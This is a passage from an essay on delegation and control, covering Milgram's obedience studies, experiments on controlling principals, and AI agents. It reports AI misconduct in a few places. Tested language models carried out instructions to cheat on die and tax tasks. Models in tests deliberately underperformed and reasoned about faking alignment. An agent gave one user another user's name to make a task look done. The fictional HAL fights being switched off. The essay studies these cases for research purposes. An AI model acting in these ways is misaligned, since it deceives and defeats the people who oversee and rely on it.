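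The other case involved Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grudge over a disciplinary warning. The UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020) explains that Morrisons asked him to send payroll data for its entire workforce to its external auditors. He did, but secretly kept a copy, which he later posted on a public file-sharing website and sent to three newspapers. More than 5,500 employees sued, according to the UK Supreme Court's case page, and Skelton went to prison. The lower courts held Morrisons liable for what he did, but the Supreme Court disagreed because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta.

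Skelton's departure from what the controller wanted was concealed sabotage, although he had completed the task. He was like a courier who delivers a parcel on time but keeps a copy of what is inside. Anyone who checked only whether the auditors had received the data would have found nothing wrong.

The important legal question was whether each man was furthering his employer's business, "however misguidedly", or solely pursuing his own interests, as 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, summarises the distinction. A delegate can openly defy a supervisor while purporting to further the employer's business, as Khan did.

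### Departures without self-interest

A delegate can depart from what the controller wanted even if it has no purposes of its own, although the idea of a frolic and the principal-agent account both assume that it has them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that most present-day AI agents, meaning programs that carry out a task in several steps on someone's behalf, arguably had no hidden agenda. Such an agent may still go wrong because its designers gave it an incomplete objective, or because it exploits a loophole in how they measure success. For example, a delivery program whose designers count parcels marked "delivered" could score well by marking every parcel that way.

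*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut by an agent in a simulated workplace. The agent couldn't find the user it needed for a task, so it gave another user that person's name. The paper distinguishes autonomy in choosing means from autonomy in choosing ends. An agent that can choose only its means can still depart from what its controller wanted, because it can pursue the goal it was given in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

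The renaming also shows why the three questions are harder to answer for a machine. The new name would mislead anyone who checked only whether the right user appeared, even if the agent did not intend to hide anything. Whether the agent knew that the controller wanted something else depends on whether it represented the purpose of the task or only the words of the instruction. If it represented only the words, the renaming was closer to a misreading than to sabotage.

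A delegate may understand every instruction and use its discretion honestly, yet still judge badly. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) imagines a personal assistant that receives an urgent warning from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The workplace warning should come first, unless one of the school messages says that a child is injured and on the way to hospital. An assistant that otherwise mentions the school event first has noticed everything and has no interest of its own in the order, but has misjudged what matters to the user.

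A delegate sometimes departs from what its controller wanted because another controller also directs it. When an organisation uses a commercial AI model to help with decisions, the vendor has already trained the model to favour some recommendations over others. Park calls this *stacked delegation*. The organisation can change its own instructions but not the limits set by the vendor. Similarly, if a dispatcher tells a courier to leave a parcel on a doorstep and the courier's agency forbids it, the courier departs from the dispatcher's order by following the agency's rule.

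Park uses a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions to work out how far instructions must move a model to change its recommendation. If the model starts by favouring one of two options with probability *p*, the distance to the point where it favours neither is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9, and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. If the vendor's training keeps the model from moving that far, no instruction from the organisation will reverse the recommendation. Park compared versions of an open model before and after such training, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The same limits can prevent harmful advice, so the organisation may want them in other cases.

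Machines may still conceal or resist. Tomašev and colleagues add in a footnote that, in controlled tests, advanced language models have deliberately underperformed and reasoned about pretending to share their trainers' aims. They argue that a controller who has ruled out such motives still has to guard against other kinds of departure.

### Resistance without loss of control, and loss without resistance

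The courier who refuses at noon to go to the clinic is resisting. But if the courier hands back the parcel and the dispatcher has a second courier who can get there in three hours, the parcel arrives at three o'clock, two hours early. The dispatcher has some trouble and perhaps extra expense, but never loses control of the delivery.

Whether the dispatcher loses control depends on when the courier refuses. If the same courier refuses at four o'clock, the replacement can't arrive before seven, so the dispatcher has lost control of getting the parcel there by five, even though the later refusal may be no more hostile than the earlier one.

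Replacing a delegate also takes more than ending its authority. Dias Ferreira distinguishes revoking an AI agent's mandate, which ends its right to act for someone, from shutting it down, which stops it from running. These powers may belong to different parties, such as a customer who can revoke the mandate and a vendor who can shut down the agent. Similarly, a dispatcher can dismiss the courier who has driven away with the parcel, but doing so does not stop the van.

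Control can also fail when everyone is obedient. Suppose a firm's head office orders, "Get the vaccine to the clinic by five, but hold it back if the cooling fails." A regional manager shortens this to "Vaccine to the clinic by five", and the depot passes that on to the courier. The cooling fails at three. The courier, who doesn't know about the condition, delivers the vaccine at half past four, and the depot reports a punctual delivery. Head office learns only the next day that the vaccine was useless.

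Nobody resisted head office, and each person did what the message seemed to require, but head office couldn't get what it wanted because neither its order nor the news of the failed cooling got through. Under the conditions for control set out earlier, its control loop had broken. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Here, the regional manager had no more control over whether the clinic got a usable vaccine than head office did.

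Small errors add up quickly in a long chain. If five people pass on an order, and each independently gets it right 95 per cent of the time, it reaches the end intact with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If a report comes back through the same five people with the same reliability, the chance that both messages arrive intact is about 0.60. Head office may therefore have a good chance of receiving a misleading report even though everyone in the chain is careful and loyal.

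Tomašev and colleagues expect similar trouble when AI agents pass tasks to one another. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from management theory for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking critically. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a slight misunderstanding near the start can pass down the chain because no agent stops to question it. Large differences in rank or ability can have the same effect among people, since juniors may be reluctant to say that an order makes no sense.

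The proposed remedy is for agents to notice when a request is ambiguous in its context and either challenge it or ask a person to confirm it. If a courier notices the failed cooling and phones to ask whether the clinic still wants the vaccine, the call delays the order and gives head office a chance to restore the condition that the regional manager left out.

Even if nobody phones, head office may have lost control of only one delivery. It can still achieve the larger goal by sending another vaccine in the morning if the clinic can give the injections a day later, but not if a patient needed the injection that afternoon.

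## Experiments on delegates who resist and controllers who hold on

Delegates who sabotage their work hide it, so controllers rarely learn how often it happens. Researchers can find out more by setting up a small delegated task in a laboratory, where they can record both what a delegate did and what the delegate reported. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have used this method to study delegates who disobey and controllers who are reluctant to give up control.

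### Obedience in person and by telephone

In experiments at Yale University, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to do something most people would think wrong (Milgram, 1963). Each volunteer played the teacher in what seemed to be a study of learning. Each time the learner answered wrongly, the experimenter told the teacher to give him a stronger electric shock. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels ranging from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The generator was fake, and the learner was an accomplice who followed a script.

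In Milgram's obedience experiment, the experimenter is the controller and the teacher is the delegate. The teacher has little discretion but can refuse to go on. Milgram counted teachers as fully obedient only if they went all the way to 450 volts.

Milgram ran 23 versions. In one, the experimenter stayed in the room while the learner protested from next door and complained about his heart, and 65 per cent of teachers obeyed fully, according to Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*. In another, the experimenter left after his first instructions and gave the rest by telephone. Full obedience fell to 23 per cent, according to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos. Each of these two versions had 40 teachers, so 26 obeyed fully with the experimenter in the room and 9 with him on the telephone. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to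 explain the gap. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 23 to 62 percentage points.

In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram describes teachers who took orders by telephone and secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered. Some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Milgram thought they found this easier than openly defying the experimenter.

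When the experimenter was in the room, he could see which switch the teacher pressed, so a teacher who wanted to spare the learner had to defy him openly. On the telephone he had only the teacher's word, and some teachers pressed the lowest switch and lied about it to protect the learner. Economists would call this hidden action, though they usually have in mind a delegate who hides what he does for his own gain.

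Milgram's main measure counts any teacher who stopped short of 450 volts as disobedient, whether they walked out or pretended to comply. The fall in obedience from 65 to 23 per cent therefore shows that people resist more readily when the experimenter is at a distance, but not how much of the extra resistance was covert. A controller who relied on the teachers' reports would have thought them more obedient than they were.

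Distance from the learner, by contrast, increased obedience. Full obedience was 40 per cent when the learner sat in the same room as the teacher, and 30 per cent when their hands touched. It rose to 92.5 per cent when the teacher wasn't directly responsible for giving the shock. A controller who divides up a harmful task may therefore meet less resistance from those who don't perform the harmful step. Across the 21 versions in which obedience meant continuing to the maximum shock, 43.6 per cent of 740 people obeyed.

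Researchers who worked through Milgram's archive have questioned parts of his account. A psychiatrist who interviewed 40 of the most distressed teachers found no lasting emotional harm. But a Macmillan textbook notes that Nicholson in 2011 and Perry in 2013 reported less thorough debriefing and greater distress than Milgram had suggested. Perry also argued that many teachers had suspected the shocks were fake. If so, some of the 65 per cent who obeyed may have continued because they thought the learner was safe. But suspicion can't easily explain why some teachers secretly gave weak shocks, because they had no reason to spare a learner they thought was safe.

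Ethical rules now keep researchers from repeating the full procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a version that stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to leave. About 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten switches on a shortened scale. Both experiments support Milgram's finding that many people obey, but neither repeated the telephone condition, so they don't test his report of covert evasion.

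Milgram's teachers faced high stakes if they believed the experimenter, but they had only just met him and had no reason to expect to see him again. A chauffeur who lies to an employer risks losing the job and may have to keep up the lie for years, during which the employer may find out. The teachers who resisted were also refusing to be cruel, so their behaviour doesn't show that distance makes delegates more likely to cheat for their own benefit.

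### What a minimum costs the controller

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested whether prior restraint, such as a speed limiter on a delivery van, makes delegates less willing to do more than they must.

In their game, an agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent gives up some number of points *x*, and the principal receives twice that number:

$$\text{agent's points} = 120 - x, \qquad \text{principal's points} = 2x$$

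An agent who cares only about their own points gives nothing. One who wants an equal result gives 40, which leaves both players with 80. Before the agent chooses, the principal can leave the choice free or impose a small minimum. Falk and Kosfeld asked each agent how much they would give in each case, and tested minimums of 5, 10 and 20 in separate groups of about 70 pairs.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when the choice was free | Average given when the principal imposed the minimum |
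|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The minimum stopped selfish agents from giving nothing, but the average amount given fell in all three groups. Principals who imposed a minimum of 10 received 35 points on average, compared with 46 for those who left the choice free. Most agents gave less when controlled, and many of them said they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

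Whether a minimum pays depends on how many agents are selfish and how strongly the others react. Let *s* be the share of agents who would give nothing if they had a free choice, *m* the minimum, and *d* the average amount by which the other agents cut what they give. Imposing the minimum pays only if

$$s\,m > (1 - s)\,d$$

If 30 per cent of agents are selfish and the minimum is 10, the principal gains from imposing it as long as the others cut their contributions by less than about 4.3 points. If half are selfish, the others can cut theirs by almost 10 and the principal still gains. Two experiments can therefore both find that agents resent control but get different results on whether it benefits the principal.

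In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with a total of 476 students. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but these costs usually did not outweigh the gains from the minimum. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists the outcome as mixed.

In an extension with 270 people, everyone received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. People may react more strongly to distrust when points are imaginary than when they are worth money, so the effect may not grow with the stakes.

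Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, report that other researchers found milder reactions to control when agents could see a legitimate purpose for it, such as preventing theft.

The game measures a fairly mild reaction to control. An agent who gives 10 when the minimum is 10 obeys the rule and withholds only the extra points the principal hoped for, and no agent could hide a choice or escape with the points. The players also dealt with each other only once and anonymously. Over several years, a driver might get used to a speed limiter or resent it more, and the firm might learn which drivers need one.

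### Paying to keep the right to decide

A controller can also give a delegate more freedom than the job requires, hoping for more effort in return. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied how willing people are to do this in *The Lure of Authority*. Their experiment was based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal and an agent both look into the options before one of them decides.

Herz and Zihlmann, who later used the same game, describe how it works. The two players see 36 cards on a screen. One lies face up and pays both of them a small amount. Among the 35 face-down cards, a red one is best for the principal, a blue one is best for the agent, and the rest pay nothing. Each player chooses an effort *E* from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of learning where every card is. In points, that effort costs

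$$25\left(\frac{E}{100}\right)^2$$

The principal starts with the right to decide and can transfer it to the agent before either makes any effort. As in the model, whoever holds the right then picks their own favourite if they know where it is, and otherwise follows the other player's recommendation if there is one.

To see how a transfer can benefit both players, suppose each player's own favourite pays them 40 points and the face-up card pays each of them 10. The agent's favourite pays the principal 35, but the principal's favourite pays the agent only 20. If each player maximises expected points and expects the other to do the same, the results are:

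| | Principal keeps the right | Principal transfers the right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal learns where the cards are | 43% | 27% |
| Chance that the agent learns where the cards are | 34% | 55% |
| Principal's expected points after the cost of effort | 23.2 | 25.5 |
| Agent's expected points after the cost of effort | 17.2 | 20.2 |

Both players do better if the principal gives up the right to decide. The agent's favourite gives the principal only 5 points less than the red card, and the agent does more of the searching.

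Fehr and colleagues found that principals transferred the right to decide in only about 40 per cent of the situations where doing so would have earned them more. Underestimating the agents doesn't fully explain this, since most principals would have earned more by transferring the right even if the agents had worked only as hard as the principals expected.

Principals seem to have disliked it when an agent overruled them. Some principals transferred the right, learned where the cards were, and then saw the agent choose the blue card anyway. They were less likely to transfer the right again in the next round than principals who had learned nothing, although the blue card paid both the same. In another version, the principal could never learn where the cards were, so the agent had nothing to overrule. Principals transferred the right more often in that version, even though they gained less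 from doing so.

Fehr and colleagues suggest that principals wanted to avoid regret. Principals who know where the red card is and watch the agent pick the blue one know exactly what they lost by handing over control, so they have more to regret than principals who never learned where the red card was. Enjoyment of power alone does not easily explain why principals gave up control more readily when they could not learn where the red card was.

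The right to decide also changed how hard people worked. Players who held it made more effort than was profitable, while 30 to 50 per cent of those without it made none. An effort of 5 costs only about a sixteenth of a point, so making no effort was almost never the best choice. Regret may also explain some of the inaction, since a player who makes no effort never has to see good information go unused.

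Herz and Zihlmann found that agents also work less hard when they think the principal shouldn't have kept the right. They compared two versions of the game that differed only in how much the red card, the principal's favourite, paid the agent. When the principal keeps the right, this amount gives the agent no reason to change effort, because effort matters only if the principal accepts the agent's recommendation, which is the blue card. Yet agents put in about 7 per cent less effort when the red card paid them much less. They also thought it less legitimate for the principal to keep the right, and those whose opinion changed most tended to cut their effort most.

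As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who transfers the right to decide cannot then stop a bad choice, and people might be less reluctant to delegate if they could. The amounts at stake are also small, and the principal gets the right back in the next round. A company director who hands over a decision has far more to lose if it goes wrong, but may have worked with the manager long enough to know which decisions are safe to delegate.

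### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

People may be more willing to delegate something they would rather not be seen doing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let people lie for money, either directly or through a delegate.

In the basic task, a participant watched ten rolls of a die and reported the numbers, earning one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while ten false sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple computer program in one of three ways. Köbis and colleagues ran the experiment once with 597 people, who had to use the method they got, and once with 801, who could choose to report for themselves instead. About half of those with the choice delegated, and the results were very similar:

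| Method | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each number | 95% |
| Writing rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by proposing that people don't like to think of themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit gets someone the same lie as writing "if the die shows 1, report 6", but without having to state it. Giving a delegate discretion can therefore suit a controller regardless of the delegate's skill, because it leaves the delegate to choose the dishonest means.

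Some of the difference may come from how Köbis and colleagues counted honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone who picked a setting at random would have appeared honest 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent they found. Choosing one of three data sets at random would have given 33 per cent. The main findings held when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into groups, so the counting rule can't explain everything. But the drop from 50 to 15 per cent isn't a reliable measure of how much more willing people were to cheat.

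To compare human and machine delegates, the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between instructions for people and those for machines. Another 975 people and four language models then carried out the instructions.

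Human and AI delegates both nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, while about half of the human delegates refused. Köbis and colleagues checked whether the wording was responsible by giving each kind of delegate the instructions meant for the other, and the difference remained.

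The same pattern appeared in a task closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, on which they paid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing, fewer than in the die task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar kind of wrongdoing. Across the two tasks, human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. In the tax task, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent.

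The human delegates lost a little money by refusing. In the die task, they earned 5 cents for each reported number that matched what the instruction's writer wanted. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a delegate who reported honestly when the writer wanted ten sixes earned 10 cents instead of 50. Only one of the four instructions each delegate received counted for payment, so refusing one such instruction cost 10 cents on average. Someone who could lose a job by refusing might act differently. The delegates also never met the person who had written the instruction, so they could refuse without an argument, much like the teachers in Milgram's experiment who received their orders by telephone.

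Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models refuse to cheat on the die task by adding warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting it. They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly refused after any of the warnings. The other three models still complied more often than not, except when the ban came at the end of the user's message. That placement is awkward because a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a ban on cheating.

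A model that refuses after such a ban has followed one instruction instead of another, while the human delegates refused without anyone telling them to. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would refuse for reasons of its own. Köbis and colleagues ran these tests in January 2025, and the companies have since released newer models, so the percentages describe only the four models tested.

Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, published in 2022, reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The game rewards cooperation if enough people join in, whereas the die task pays each person to lie.

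A controller who wants dishonest results may be able to get them by choosing a dishonest delegate, without giving an order that the delegate might refuse. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose a delegate after seeing its past reports of die rolls. People preferred dishonest delegates, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Controllers in longer relationships could select delegates the same way. Employers, for example, learn over time which staff will go along with a lie, whereas the participants gave one-off instructions to strangers or machines.

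Even so, after doing the die task themselves and writing instructions for both kinds of delegate, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. The figure was the same for the tax task. Honest participants felt this most strongly, but most of those who had cheated agreed.

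## Why people delegate, and when an able delegate is a danger

Most participants who had tried the die task said they would rather do it themselves next time. Outside the laboratory, people still delegate constantly, often to gain more control over a result. A visitor who doesn't know a city hires a chauffeur to be surer of catching a train, but may then feel uneasy because someone else is driving.

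### The control paradox

Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, describes the same tension on a larger scale, in technology and politics. People often introduce software and robots to improve their control over a task, then fear that the machines will take control from them. Similarly, voters delegate power to representatives in the hope of better government, but many come to feel that their representatives neglect them. Di Nucci thinks this lack of direct control may be one cause of populism, and that a better understanding of delegation might help.

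The two halves of the paradox concern control over different things. By hiring the chauffeur, the visitor gains control over catching the train and gives up control over which lane the car is in. Suppose the visitor would catch the train on 70 per cent of trips when driving, and a willing chauffeur would catch it on 95 per cent. Let *q* be the chance that the chauffeur defies the visitor and misses the train. Delegating makes the visitor more likely to catch it if

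$$(1 - q) \times 0.95 > 0.70, \quad \text{so} \quad q < 0.26$$

The visitor would do better with a chauffeur who rebelled on one trip in four than by driving, but the unease is still reasonable. The visitor has swapped the risk of not knowing the roads for a risk that depends on another person's will, and may have no idea how large *q* is.

The political case is less clear, because a voter who resents having no direct say over a law would have had only one vote among millions in a referendum on it. Some of the powerlessness voters feel may therefore come from how many of them there are rather than from delegation.

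### The ideal of direct control

In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio question the ideal behind this unease, that people ought to have direct and conscious control over whatever matters to them. They begin with HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At first HAL works faster and more reliably than the crew could. Then it malfunctions, and when the crew decide to deactivate it, it fights them for control of the ship and tries to kill them all.

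Their case against the ideal starts with ordinary skills. Beginners at tennis look at the racket to make sure it meets the ball, but good players no longer need to. People who have typed a PIN many times don't think of the digits. In each case the person has become skilled enough to hand the task to processes in the body that run without conscious attention. People who insisted on attending to every step would walk, type and play worse.

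Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio explain this by separating control from controlling. Controlling is an activity, such as watching, checking and adjusting. Control is a capacity that a person can have while doing nothing, and can lack despite doing a great deal of controlling. In their example, a security guard watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that robbers came in from underneath.

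Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio then extend the point to machines. The lights in their office corridor come on automatically when someone walks in, and they go off even when people are lazy or forgetful. The department therefore has better control over its energy use, although nobody flicks a switch any more. They make a weaker claim, that handing over the activity of controlling need not reduce control, and a stronger one, that it can increase control. The stronger claim holds only if the system does the job better than the people did. They acknowledge that organisations sometimes automate for other reasons, such as commercial pressure.

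Everything then depends on keeping what Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio call overall control. The department has it if its members chose the lights at a meeting and could reverse the decision at another one. If the university's administrators imposed the lights and won't listen, the department has no control over them, however well the lights work. Overall control of the lights doesn't require a shut-down button, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think overall control of military drones does. A political leader who approved the use of drones that nobody could switch off might be responsible for what they did, but would no longer control them.

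They also name two situations in which direct, conscious control is better. In the first, the routine that guides someone's behaviour may conflict with their wider goals, as when a driver on a Saturday outing turns off towards the office from habit. In the second, somebody else might take over the behaviour and turn it against the person, as a kidnapper could by bribing a chauffeur.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from the body to outside systems. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that people can be as ignorant about their own bodies and minds as about machines, and that bodies malfunction too. This answers a worry about knowledge and reliability, but it ignores the difference between a malfunction and an opponent. A tennis player's wrist may fail, but it won't study the player's corrections and work around them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are right that a lack of direct control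 is not in itself a reason for fear. But if a delegate has aims of its own, those may be a reason, and the controller has to ask what the delegate wants and what it could do.

Spinellis applies the same reasoning to current AI in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a 2026 blog post. He complains that people treat delegation to AI agents as immoral, although managers have delegated and outsourced work for decades. To him, much of the resistance looks like a moral panic that judges a new technology by its most alarming failures. He holds that whether it is wise to delegate to an AI agent depends on the task and the controls, as it does when delegating to people.

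### Responding to the right reasons

People can reverse a delegation through meetings and shut-down buttons, but they can also control a delegate while it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer an account of this kind of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human input. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. Putting a person somewhere in the process isn't enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

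Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

They take the first condition from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, in which Sally guides the car because her steering responds to reasons. They treat the machine as part of the way a person makes and carries out decisions, so the machine must respond to reasons too. They base their definition of responding on the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different.

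An image classifier shows why behaving correctly isn't enough. It seemed able to tell wolves from huskies, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The same test works for a chauffeur who disobeys an order. A passenger who is reading a newspaper says "go straight on". A child runs into the road, and the chauffeur swerves. The swerve tracks the child if two conditionals hold:

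$$\text{child} \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \text{swerve}, \qquad \neg\,\text{child} \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg\,\text{swerve}$$

The arrow with a box means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". This chauffeur would have gone straight on if the child had not been there. Another chauffeur might turn off at the same place because he wants to pass a friend's house, and would miss the child only by luck. Both cars take the same path, but only the first chauffeur responds to a reason the passenger would care about.

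Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain how a delegate can ignore an order and still serve the person who gave it. They arrange reasons by how closely they bear on a particular movement, from *proximal* reasons, such as an intention to steer left now, to more general *distal* ones, such as a plan to get home safely or a rule of the road. A passenger's order to "go straight on" expresses a proximal reason, but the passenger gives it for the sake of a distal one, which is to reach the station without hurting anybody.

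Under one simple policy they describe, a car acts on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy is driving home in thick fog. She prefers to steer, and the car lets her, but it swerves gently around a wreck in her lane that she can't see. If the car had kept following her steering, she would have hit the wreck and never got home.

In 2016, a Tesla using its driver-assistance system hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car was perfectly responsive to his proximal reasons, because it would have slowed if he had braked. But it detected neither the lorry nor his inability to intervene, so it failed to respond to his plan to arrive safely. They conclude that better automation can sometimes give people more control than extra human intervention would.

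By this account, the passenger with the newspaper keeps control when the chauffeur swerves. The chauffeur hasn't resisted, since the passenger would have wanted the swerve. If the passenger instead looks up, sees the child and repeats "go straight on", a chauffeur who swerves knows that the passenger wants otherwise. The chauffeur is then resisting, and the passenger has lost control of the car's path.

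Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still count the car as under meaningful human control, because the reasons that matter may belong to designers, legislators or society at large rather than the operator. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar case, in which a man named John reaches the same wreck. He wants to drive on, but his car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help the victims. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim that cars should do this. They say reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a vehicle ought to follow.

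A system can therefore be under "meaningful human control" without being controlled by the person who delegated the task, as John's car is. Such control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an attack as controlled, though unlawful, if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war and the weapon does what the commander wants.

The tracing condition covers a failure that the delegate's conduct may not reveal. Suppose a hire firm knows that its chauffeur sees badly at night but thinks passengers are responsible for choosing when to travel. The passenger accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the chauffeur's eyesight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who don't. No one both understands the risk and feels responsible for it, so nobody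 is likely to act before an accident.

### Whether responsiveness secures recall

A chauffeur who responds to every good reason this morning may not do so next year. Tracking concerns how a delegate would behave given the way it works now. A delegate that tracks well could still change later, and people might then be unable to take the job back. HAL was an excellent delegate until it began to malfunction, and it fought the crew when they decided to switch it off.

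A defender can reply that a controller's decision to end the arrangement is itself one of the relevant reasons. A chauffeur who would swerve for a child but wouldn't hand back the keys fails to track a very important one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so a passenger who has never asked for the keys has not yet shown that the chauffeur meets the condition.

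This reply makes recall part of control but doesn't ensure that recall will work. A controller most needs to recall a delegate when it has stopped responding to reasons, and the recall will fail then if it only gives the delegate another reason to consider. The controller therefore needs some means that works without the delegate's cooperation, such as a spare key or the driving instructor's separate brake pedal. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio similarly demand a shut-down button on drones.

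The controller also has to know when to intervene. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research group leader whose AI agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, the agent would save her no time. If she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she might discover a breach of confidence only after it had done harm.

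Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the controlling before the agent starts. The group leader writes down rules, values and when the agent must refer a matter to her. After each round of work, she inspects what it did and revises the rules. A manager can leave more unsaid with a human secretary, who has picked up the profession's norms and can answer the question "do you see why this matters?" They think nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, whose dispositions may have drifted from what its user intended.

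This arrangement gives the group leader regular chances to notice a change and withdraw the task. During a round, it protects her only to the extent that the agent applies the conditions correctly or a separate mechanism enforces them. An arrangement can therefore be strong in responsiveness and weak in recall, or the reverse.

### Intelligence, obedience and mercenaries

People choose delegates for their abilities, and if a delegate resists recall, the controller has to overcome those same abilities. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, saw a general conflict here in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he observed that people wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He expected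 machines to outwit their masters eventually, as the philosopher slaves of the ancient world had.

"Subservience" can mean two things. If it means carrying out every order as given, it conflicts with intelligence almost as a matter of logic. An intelligent chauffeur who sees that obeying the order "go straight on" would now kill a child can act on what he sees only by disobeying. But a delegate can also be subservient by devoting itself to the controller's aims, and then intelligence helps it to serve.

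To show that intelligence conflicts with this second kind of subservience, Wiener would need a further premise about what intelligent delegates want. He takes one, without argument, from the comparison with slaves. An enslaved philosopher wanted to be free, which was an excellent reason to resist, but a less clever slave had the same reason. The philosopher's cleverness made his resistance more likely to succeed.

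Wiener also worried about machines that obey. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* quotes his warning about a machine that plays a war game by rules that don't match what a country really wants. It might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also recalls the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broom that has no intelligence and is perfectly subservient nearly drowns the apprentice who set it to carry water.

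Machiavelli described a similar bind for rulers who hire soldiers, in a passage from *The Prince* quoted in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). He argued that a ruler can't trust a mercenary captain who is an excellent soldier, because the captain will seek his own greatness by oppressing the ruler, or by oppressing others against the ruler's wishes. A captain who isn't an excellent soldier "ruins you in the ordinary way", by losing.

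Unlike Wiener, Machiavelli states the delegate's motive. His captains are ambitious, and they fight for pay, not for the city that employs them. He advised rulers to rely on their own citizens instead. His argument applies only to able delegates with this kind of ambition, but a ruler who can't tell which captains have it is still at risk.

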